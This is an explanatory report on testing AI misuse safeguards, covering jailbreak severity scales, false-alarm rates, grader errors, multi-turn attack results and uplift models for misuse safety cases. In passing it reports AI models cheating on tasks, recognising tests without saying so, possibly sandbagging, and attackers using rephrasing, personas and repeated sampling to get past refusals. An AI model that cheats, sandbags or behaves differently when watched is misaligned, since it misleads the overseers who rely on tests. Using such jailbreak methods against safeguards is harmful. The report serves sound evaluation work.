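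The time needed to break a safeguard is easier to relate to a threat model than a success rate is. A safeguard that takes an expert a day to break may be enough against impulsive novices, who would probably need far longer, but not against a well-funded group. But this time depends on the attacker. One red-teamer may already know a trick that takes another a week to discover, and a technique that took seven hours to develop takes minutes to reuse once someone posts it online. Results from several people, including those who gave up, would be more informative than a single team's time.

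The hours an attack takes also don't measure what the attacker gains. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because compliance doesn't measure whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

### Severity ratings

A severity rating combines how easily someone can find and use a jailbreak with what it lets them do. Security teams already rate software flaws in this way to decide which to fix first. Kumari, in *Explained*, reported on November 9, 2026, that the Frontier Model Forum had released a first version of such a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework has four components, each scored from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the two ends of each scale:

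| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
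| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components make up a severity score and the last two a likelihood score. The Forum adds the two scores to get a final rating, from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating. For example, a jailbreak that any novice can find and use scores high on likelihood, but it does not get a serious rating if it only helps to knock a website offline, because criminals already sell that service.

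Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July. It adds up four scores to place a jailbreak on one of five levels, each several times more serious than the last. Reviewers may then raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain automatically gets the lowest level.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that let a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same result today would rate zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

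The moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it can mislead as a measure of progress. If a company's jailbreak ratings drop from "high" to "low" over a year, the company may have improved its filters, or a rival may have released an unprotected model that can do the same things. A company that reports ratings should therefore also publish the score for each component and the date of the comparison.

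Who does the rating also matters. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and co-wrote the AI Frontiers article on jailbreak disclosure, complains that developers contest the severity of the jailbreaks his group reports and unilaterally set the timetable for fixing them. A common scale could narrow these disputes if outsiders can apply it too. The Forum's members include the companies that would receive the ratings. For now, it is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft.

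### False alarms

A filter that blocked every request would get a perfect score on all five measures, so testers also need to know how often a filter blocks legitimate requests. Harmful requests are rare, so wrongly blocking even a small percentage of legitimate ones can affect many people.

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter flags 95% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the rest. Out of 10 million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.2% of the conversations it flags are harmful.

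A company that reported only the 95% detection rate would make this filter sound better than it is. Blocking every flagged conversation would turn away more than 500 legitimate users for each harmful one. If staff instead reviewed each flagged conversation for two minutes, they would need nearly 1,700 hours to find 95 harmful ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

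A second, more thorough filter that checks only the flagged conversations would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about 90 correct alarms and 250 false ones would remain, so roughly a quarter of the alarms would be right. The company would also miss five more harmful conversations. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because both filters may well flag the same harmless questions.

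False alarms also affect some users more than others. Someone who asks for recipes may never see one, while a virologist or a security engineer may see them every day. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models, and acknowledged that this meant blocking many harmless requests. It also chose to block penetration testing, in which companies hire people to attack their own systems, until it had better ways to limit this help to legitimate users.

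The same model blocked every plain harmful request from FAR.AI before generating anything, and it withstood all 1,500 attacks. But FAR.AI sent it no legitimate requests, so the leaderboard can't show how much of that resistance came from blocking too much.

Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs each of its more than 1,000 expert-written harmful requests with a harmless one. Each model gets a risk score and an "over-refusal" score. These scores aren't enough to work out how many of a safeguard's flags would be correct in everyday use. To calculate that, a developer has to combine error rates measured on its own traffic with an estimate of what share of conversations are harmful.

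A company that knows both rates can see the trade-off between them. If the filter in the example caught 90% of harmful conversations instead of 95%, but wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the others, it would miss five more harmful conversations in 10 million and wrongly flag about 49,000 fewer harmless ones. This second filter is clearly better for blocking spam, but a company trying to block help with biological weapons might reasonably keep the first and work on a quick way for legitimate users to appeal.

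## When does a good test score mislead?

A good test score misleads when readers think it measures something that the test didn't measure. If a filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests in a test, the filter may be very good, or the testers may have chosen requests that any filter would block. Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. They have worried about it for decades because they can't directly observe much of what they study, such as ideology or democracy. Testers can't directly observe a safeguard's resistance to misuse either, so they have to infer it from the answers to particular requests.

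### From a harm to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from political science that separates four levels: everything people might mean by a concept, the explicit definition researchers settle on, the procedures they use to measure it, and the resulting numbers.

In their main example, a team wants to know how much a chatbot demeans social groups. It defines demeaning text by patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, trains people to spot each pattern, and adds up the counts. A colleague might notice that the patterns leave out common slurs. Counting more carefully wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in the definition. Keeping the levels separate also lets more people find such faults. For example, a virologist who can't program may still see that a list of requests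 omits the hardest step in making a weapon.

To test a misuse safeguard, testers define the harm, choose requests that represent it, choose attackers, grade the answers, and combine the grades into a rate. A mistake in any of these five steps affects the rate, and readers who see only the rate can't detect the mistake.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to attack success rates. They argue that two rates are comparable if both accurately estimate the same kind of quantity. AI researchers quite often compare rates that estimate different quantities, which is like calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

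### Requests that aren't harmful

A sensible model can score worse than an overcautious one if the test includes requests that are fine to answer. In a jailbreak study, Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were meant to break AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, the models answered between 31% and 52% of them. But one request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two.

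FAR.AI wrote the requests for its July leaderboard more carefully. It divided each domain into six subdomains, wrote six technical requests for each, and had two experts rate every request. The experts agreed less in chemistry and explosives, where a dangerous procedure may also have an industrial use. Timm and colleagues reply that the models treated nearly all of these requests as harmful and refused them when there was no jailbreak. Those refusals are only moderately reassuring, since models also refuse harmless requests.

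The evidence that a test represents the harm is stronger when its scores predict what happens in use. After a long-running model misbehaved inside the company, OpenAI built tests from the failures it observed. It reports that improving the model's scores on those tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use.

### One attempt or 392

Chouldechova and colleagues also examined a study in which Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established rival method on 31%. The attack only varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Huang and colleagues collected 392 answers to each request and graded the most promising one, but they collected only one answer per request for the rival method. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers have a 98% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

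Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models and graded one answer at a time. The success rate stayed at about 20% under almost every setting, so most of the apparent advantage came from trying more often. They also sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to the smaller model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got at least one answer graded as harmful for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study reached 88%. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different graders. Still, anyone who presents a sophisticated new attack should first show that it beats asking the same question repeatedly.

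### Attackers who give up or never adapt

In May 2026 the networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with single-turn attacks, which consist of one message, and multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker continues the conversation after a refusal, for example by rephrasing the request, adopting a persona or escalating gradually. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports a sample of about 30,000 single-turn prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in more than 1,400 conversations.

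The models ranked differently on single-turn and multi-turn attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed in a low single-digit percentage of single-turn attacks but nearly 25% of multi-turn ones. The failure rates of Anthropic's models also started in the low single digits but rose only to between 11% and 16%. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did rather badly on single-turn attacks but had the lowest multi-turn failure rate, about 8%. A buyer who looked only at single-turn scores could have ruled out the model that did best against multi-turn attacks.

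If Cisco divided its attacks evenly, each model faced about 2,000 single-turn prompts and 460 multi-turn attacks. Samples of that size are large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference between 25% and 73%, but the difference between 8% and 11% could easily be chance. Attacks within the same conversation probably resemble one another, which would make the true margins of error wider than the sample sizes suggest.

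Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits when customers believe that models are unsafe on their own. It tested the models without the extra filters that companies often add, and its single-turn attacks succeeded most often at eliciting hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often a finished product would help someone build a weapon. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, also overstated the case when she told Help Net Security that single-turn benchmarks cover scenarios "that attackers don't use". FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models using single messages, some with scripted follow-ups.

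Scripted attacks also go out of date. FAR.AI adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because developers patch the exact wording of any that circulate widely. A model may therefore resist every attack in an old library but fail against a light rewrite of one of them. FAR.AI also sent developers its unredacted results so that they could improve their defences. If it ran the same 1,500 attacks again next year, a better score might only mean that developers had used those results to block those particular attacks.

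### Errors by the grader

Testers usually have AI models grade the answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. If the true success rate is *p*, graders as fallible as FAR.AI's, which counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, will on average report

0.764*p* + 0.023(1 − *p*).

If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of 10,000 attacks, 100 answers are harmful, and the graders catch 76 of them. They also wrongly flag about 228 of the 9,900 harmless answers, so the reported rate is 3.0%, three times the true one. For a model with a true rate of 0.1%, the reported rate is 2.4%. The tenfold difference in safety almost disappears because most of the answers flagged in both cases are harmless. Above a true rate of about 9%, the harmful answers the graders miss outnumber the harmless ones they flag, which makes a model look safer than it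 is.

A tester can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate, but the estimate is imprecise when the rate is low. FAR.AI's 2.3% comes from eight errors in 354 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, so with a reported rate of 3%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.5%. It is safer to have people check every answer the graders flag, which in the first example means reading 304 answers instead of 10,000. False positives affect FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks less, because an attack has to succeed on 75% of requests to count.

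A grader can also make different errors on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful answers half the time, and a grader that judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. The reported failure rates can still be 46% and 60%, if the grader flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. An earlier jailbreak study had this problem with Claude 2.1, which had an unusual way of responding safely that graders often mistook for compliance.

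People also make mistakes. FAR.AI's staff first labelled five of 100 answers from GPT-5.5 as successful attacks. Reviewers who didn't know the earlier verdicts reversed all five. They reviewed only the answers on which the first labeller and the graders had disagreed, so any mistakes both made are still in the data.

Grading rules can matter even more than the errors. METR tried to estimate the length of coding task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

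### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that its models' ability to recognise tests can make results overstate or understate how often the models will misbehave in use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) adds that each new generation of models is better at detecting invented data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that look planted. A test that seemed realistic to one model may therefore look artificial to the next.

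Models can behave worse in a test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six models, working as agents, respected warnings they came across during a task, and compared the results with similar cases from real use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

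The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. According to Infobae, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. In an experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose substantially raised their success rates and naming the wrong one substantially lowered them.

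*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that its environment was part of a benchmark. The model took a planted opportunity to cheat in 34% of runs, and adding one line about the benchmark reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

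Because the effect can raise or lower scores, readers can't correct for it by marking every score down. Rankings can mislead too, although OpenAI considers fixed tests useful for comparing models. If one model scores 50% in a test and 60% in use, and another scores 45% in the test and 82% in use, the second is much safer in practice despite its lower test score.

It is also hard to know how often models recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites testing by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic therefore looks for signs of recognition inside its models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*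 that the company says little about which way the choices went or how much they changed. The objection is fair because the model could have been either more or less careful than usual in those transcripts.

A model might also deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous capabilities, which evaluators call sandbagging. The developer might then give the model weaker safeguards than it needs. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic considers sandbagging possible. Tests of separate filters are probably less vulnerable to these problems, since a filter only scores text and doesn't plan what to do.

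Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI replays recent conversations and has the new model answer in place of the old one. However, OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such data because users' conversations are private. Often, therefore, only the company that sells a model has access to the most realistic evidence about it.

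### Training on the test, and testing something else

Training a model on the test questions can also raise its score. Developers sometimes do this by accident, because public tests end up in the web pages that models learn from. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models' scores dropped little or not at all. Safeguard testers can check for this by keeping some requests and attacks secret and comparing the results on the secret and public sets.

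A good test score can mislead when customers get a different version from the one tested. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The public version later ranked about 32nd.

A single setting can matter as much as the choice of model. In Cisco's study, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 88% of multi-turn attacks in its default configuration, the worst result in the study. Turning on its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, roughly halved that rate. Cisco found no public benchmark or model card that reported such differences. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings, which generally make models harder to jailbreak. Customers who choose a cheaper setting may therefore have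 less protection than the leaderboard suggests.

Results also stop applying when a developer releases a new version. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 at the start of July and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. The number of expert-built attacks that were universal in biology fell from ten to zero, but in the other four domains the newer model was about as easy to break, or easier.

### What a test report should state

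Readers can interpret the final score only if they know each decision the testers made. FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5 illustrates this.

| What to state | FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Version, settings, interface and date | Programming interface, highest reasoning setting, week of July 13, 2026 |
| Which requests represent the harm, and who checked them | 72 per domain; experts reviewed the technical half |
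| The attackers' skill and methods, and whether they could adapt | 1,000 random attacks and 500 by one expert; none adapted to the model's answers |
| What counts as a success, and after how many attempts | An attack counts if it works on at least 75% of a domain's requests |
| The grader's error rates for this system | 3.0% false successes and 23.0% missed ones, measured on Grok 4.3 |
| The margin of error | 63 of 1,000 random attacks succeeded, so the true rate is probably 5% to 8% |
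| How often the safeguard blocks legitimate requests | Not tested |

For tests of a model's own behaviour, the report should also state how often the model recognised the test and how its behaviour changed when testers told it the test's purpose. Cisco also proposes that developers publish success rates for each type of attack with every release, and that someone manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. More than half of the models in its study would need this review.

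Testers can help by also publishing the result of every attempt, with dangerous details removed. Readers can then recalculate a best-of-50 rate as a single-attempt rate and compare it with someone else's. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously, and that comparisons often can't be corrected afterwards without such detailed records.

Testers who only want to show that a safeguard can fail need far less evidence. One working jailbreak is enough, whatever its success rate, if they record the model's answer and an expert confirms that the answer is dangerous.

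## How does a test result become an estimate of harm prevented?

To estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents, a developer must combine the red team's results with estimates of how many people attempt the harm, how long they keep trying and how much AI helps them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum, Robert Kirk and colleagues, shows how to do this for a hypothetical AI assistant. In this method, a safeguard reduces harm by delaying attackers. An attacker who spends weeks looking for jailbreaks has less time for the rest of the attempt and is more likely to give up before succeeding.

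### From red-team hours to delay

The method covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one route, such as making a pathogen.

The method starts with a curve for each red-teamer that shows how many dangerous requests they got fulfilled as they spent more hours on evasion. For this curve, the developer compares each answer with the one an unprotected version of the model would give, scoring it 1 if it is equally helpful and 0 if it is useless. Red-teamers may reword a request, split it up or start with the easiest requests. They earn a bonus for beating the safeguards and should own no shares in the company, since shareholders gain if the model passes.

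Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate for methods that testers can't legally use. Suppose a red-teamer takes 30 hours to get 20 answers and would have lost two accounts. If replacing an account takes 15 hours, the 20 answers count as 60 hours' work.

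The developer combines the red-teamers' curves and extends the trend beyond the hours they worked. If getting round the safeguards clearly takes longer than the AI saves, attackers are better off without the AI, and the developer needs no further analysis. For less clear cases, Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model".

### The uplift model

The model has four equations:

(1) *U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀

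(2) *R*₀ = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

(3) *R*₂ = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

(4) *p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

The subscript 0 stands for no AI assistant, 1 for an assistant without safeguards and 2 for an assistant with them. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected attempts per year | 4 |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | $100 million |
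| *t* | Time spent on an attempt | In weeks |
| *f*(*t*) | Distribution of the time attackers spend before they stop | Half stop after 10 weeks, half after 40 |
| *p*₀(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without AI | 0.1% per week spent |
| *p*₁(*t*) | The same with an unprotected assistant | 0.4% per week spent |
| *p*₂(*t*) | The same with a protected assistant | Follows from equation 4 |
| *r* | Dangerous requests fulfilled so far | Any number |
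| *Q* | Dangerous requests an attacker makes per week with an unprotected assistant | 10 |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* requests fulfilled | *r*/10 weeks |
| *R*₀, *R*₂ | Expected damage per year | Follow from equations 2 and 3 |
| *U* | Uplift, here measured as added damage per year from all attackers | Follows from equation 1 |

The integrals run from zero to infinity and average the chance of success over attackers who stop at different times. Equation 4 links the model to the red team. An attacker with *r* answers has made as much progress as someone with the same answers from an unprotected assistant, but has taken *E*(*r*) longer to get there. (In the paper, equation 2 contains *p*₁ instead of *p*₀. This must be a misprint, since *R*₀ is the risk with no assistant.)

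In the example, the average attempt lasts 25 weeks. Without AI, it has a 2.5% chance of success, so the expected damage from four attempts a year is 4 × 2.5% × $100 million, or $10 million. With an unprotected assistant, the chance is 10% and the expected damage is $40 million. The safeguards add a tenth of a week to each request, which doubles the time needed. The chance of success falls to 0.2% per week spent, or 5% over 25 weeks, and the expected damage falls to $20 million.

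The safeguards therefore prevent $20 million of expected damage a year by reducing the uplift from $30 million to $10 million, even though a patient attacker can still get every answer.

The two-thirds figure is more reliable than the dollar figures. If experts have misjudged the number of attempts or the damage from each success, all three risks change in proportion, and the share of uplift removed is still two-thirds. But if there are 40 attempts a year instead of four, the remaining uplift rises from $10 million to $100 million. A developer that promises to keep risk below a fixed amount is therefore relying on guesses about both the number of attempts and the damage from each success.

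Averaging the red team's times can also make safeguards look better than they are. Suppose half of all attackers already know a jailbreak and are not delayed, while the other half take three times as long as they would without safeguards. Attackers still take twice as long on average, but the expected damage is about $27 million, compared with $20 million if every attacker took twice as long. Three quarters of that damage comes from the attackers who are not delayed. The developer should calculate the risk from the whole range of red-teamers' results.

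The estimate also depends on the choice of baseline. If a rival's model already gives attackers a 0.3% chance of success per week, they would cause $30 million of expected damage without this assistant. The protected assistant would add nothing to that, and even an unprotected one would add only $10 million. Developers are starting to test against baselines of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial that compared the help novices got from Reflection's model with the help they got from another company's model, Kimi K3.

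### When a universal jailbreak circulates

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, evading the safeguards takes almost no time. In the example, the expected damage returns to $40 million a year and the uplift to $30 million.

This happens gradually, because people in the middle of an attempt have made slow progress until then. If we count damage when each attempt ends, the annual rate would rise from $20 million to about $23 million after four weeks and $28 million after ten. It would reach $40 million only after 40 weeks, when every attempt that began under working safeguards had ended.

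The developer can use this time to respond. Clymer and colleagues have the developer follow three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold, keeps testing the safeguards after release, and, if it forecasts that risk will exceed the threshold, corrects the problem within one month. That could mean repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

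Suppose the company in the example sets its threshold at $25 million of expected damage a year. A universal jailbreak would push risk past that level after about six weeks, so a correction that takes a month is fast enough if the company discovers the jailbreak within two weeks. With a threshold of $22 million, the company would have only two and a half weeks to both discover and correct it. A company that releases a model with risk just below its threshold therefore needs to react much faster than one that leaves a margin.

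To check the one-month rule, Clymer and colleagues averaged many runs of a simulation in which novices start attempts at random times and the safeguards suddenly fail completely. With their example inputs, risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a month left time to spare. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and say a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

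The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. This is doubtful, because news of a working jailbreak might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. If attempts doubled in the example, the expected damage would eventually reach $80 million a year.

### Which assumptions matter most

The uplift model rests on six assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues say are false:

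1. Novices can't cause large-scale harm with less than two weeks' work.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of each other.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected assistant.
6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

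A developer can compensate by choosing inputs that overstate the risk, but for some assumptions it has little basis for choosing them.

The most important assumptions are probably that the number of attempts is fixed and that AI affects only their length. An assistant could make a project look feasible to people who would not otherwise have started it, or help a successful attacker do more damage. If the protected assistant raised the number of attempts from four to six a year, which the red team's measurements would not detect, the expected damage would be $30 million instead of $20 million, and the uplift would double.

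The assumption about answers per day determines how much patching jailbreaks quickly helps. In the example safety case, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, and experts judge that a novice benefits from at most three answers a day. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak on Monday might save 200 answers before Tuesday's patch. Those saved answers would be less useful for a project in which later questions depend on what goes wrong in the laboratory.

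The two-week minimum is more plausible for growing a pathogen than for a cyberattack, where one working program might do great damage within days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that someone can cause with only a few requests.

Attackers will also make different requests from those in the test, or make them in a different order. They can skip the requests that the safeguards block most reliably and look for those answers elsewhere. Letting red-teamers start with the easiest requests partly accounts for this.

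Whether attempts succeed independently matters less for the average, because the expected damage from four attempts is the same either way. But if several attackers use the same jailbreak, their attempts may succeed together, and the damage in a bad year could be far above the average.

### How much does AI help novices?

In the invented example, an unprotected assistant makes an attempt four times as likely to succeed. This ratio also determines how strong the safeguards need to be. Safeguards that double the time needed leave some uplift if the ratio is four, but remove all of it if the ratio is two or less. Researchers estimate the ratio by comparing volunteers who have AI with volunteers who have only the internet.

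*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed two early trials, a RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100. Neither found a statistically significant advantage from AI. Both tested older models, and neither showed whether anyone could do the physical work.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. A gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance alone about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck. After a second attempt, four people in the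 AI group had succeeded, as had either two or three in the internet-only group, for which the paper gives conflicting figures.

The pilot showed how hard it is to choose a task. If most people can finish the task without AI, a trial can't easily detect uplift, and Romero-Severson and colleagues thought theirs was too easy. The task in the largest trial was too hard.

That trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without leading AI models. The participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the results are better evidence about an unprotected assistant than a protected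 one.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The researchers had expected about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group to do so. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

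Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If that ratio applied to a whole attempt in the invented example, the unprotected assistant's uplift would be about $4 million a year instead of $30 million, and safeguards that lengthened the work by 42% would remove all of it. The uplift would be about $16 million at the top of the range, while at the bottom AI would make attackers slightly less likely to succeed.

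AI made a much larger difference when people only had to answer questions or work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report 4.16 times, which appears to be a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had less time.

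Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the people with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming its safeguards. This suggests that evasion took little time, but it is weaker evidence than a red-team curve because it is based on comments rather than measured hours. A safeguard may also let through a question from a biology test because it looks harmless.

### Why results at the bench and on question sets differ

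Laboratory work takes physical skill that is hard to put into words. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether the cells were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Novices in the lab also have to work out what to ask. Experts usually write the test questions, using the right terms and supplying the relevant facts. A novice may leave out a crucial detail or fail to notice a wrong answer. In the trial's DNA assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI ordered materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

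Errors also have different consequences on a test than in an experiment. Answering six of ten questions correctly earns a score of 60%, but an experiment may fail entirely if only six of its ten steps are performed correctly. This could explain how the AI group made more progress without finishing more often.

The advantage AI gives on question sets also depends on what resources the group without AI has. In one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and people with AI did no better than those without. The researchers suspect that AI would have helped mainly by finding the paper, but mistakes in the setup and some refusals by the models make the result harder to interpret.

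Part of the difference may be chance. The lower end of Zhang and colleagues' range corresponds to an accuracy ratio of about 2.4, just inside the laboratory range. The effect could therefore be similar in both trials, but only if it is near the edge of each range.

A developer shouldn't use either ratio unchanged for a new model. Both trials used models from 2025, and the ratio can differ even between models released together. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios from another trial of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Results from novices also don't apply to everyone. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

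Automation could narrow the gap between knowing how to do an experiment and being able to do it. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model write instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two large trials, notes that neither covers the important case where a novice uses AI to design an experiment that a robot or trained staff then carry out. Reflection's trial doesn't cover it either, because participants only wrote plans. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials.

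### From an estimate to a safety case

A risk estimate is only one part of a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain that the case must show that the system meets a safety objective, such as a chance of no more than one in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. It isn't enough to show that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests.

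The misuse safety case that Clymer and colleagues outline has one main claim, that the assistant does not raise risk from a class of harms above a threshold. Three claims support it:

- **C1.** The assistant could raise risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- **C2.** While the safeguards stay in place and the company follows its policies, risk along that route will remain below the threshold. This requires the company to correct problems within a month, the tests and the model to give an upper limit on risk a month ahead, and that limit to be below the threshold now.
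- **C3.** The company will keep the safeguards in place and effective.

This layout makes it easier to see which claims have weak support. The evidence for C1 is experts' assessment of dangerous-capability tests run on the assistant. If a trained biologist could also cause a disaster with the assistant's help, the argument fails however well the safeguards stop novices.

For C2, the safety case again relies on expert judgement to show that the requests represent the real route to harm and that the model's assumptions and inputs are cautious enough. It also assumes that the assistant behaves in tests as it would in use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Because newer models often recognise tests, a developer would now need new evidence for that assumption.

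The main evidence for C3 is the company's own policies, which it can change. An outsider can't rely on C3 unless someone can stop the company from weakening the safeguards after release.

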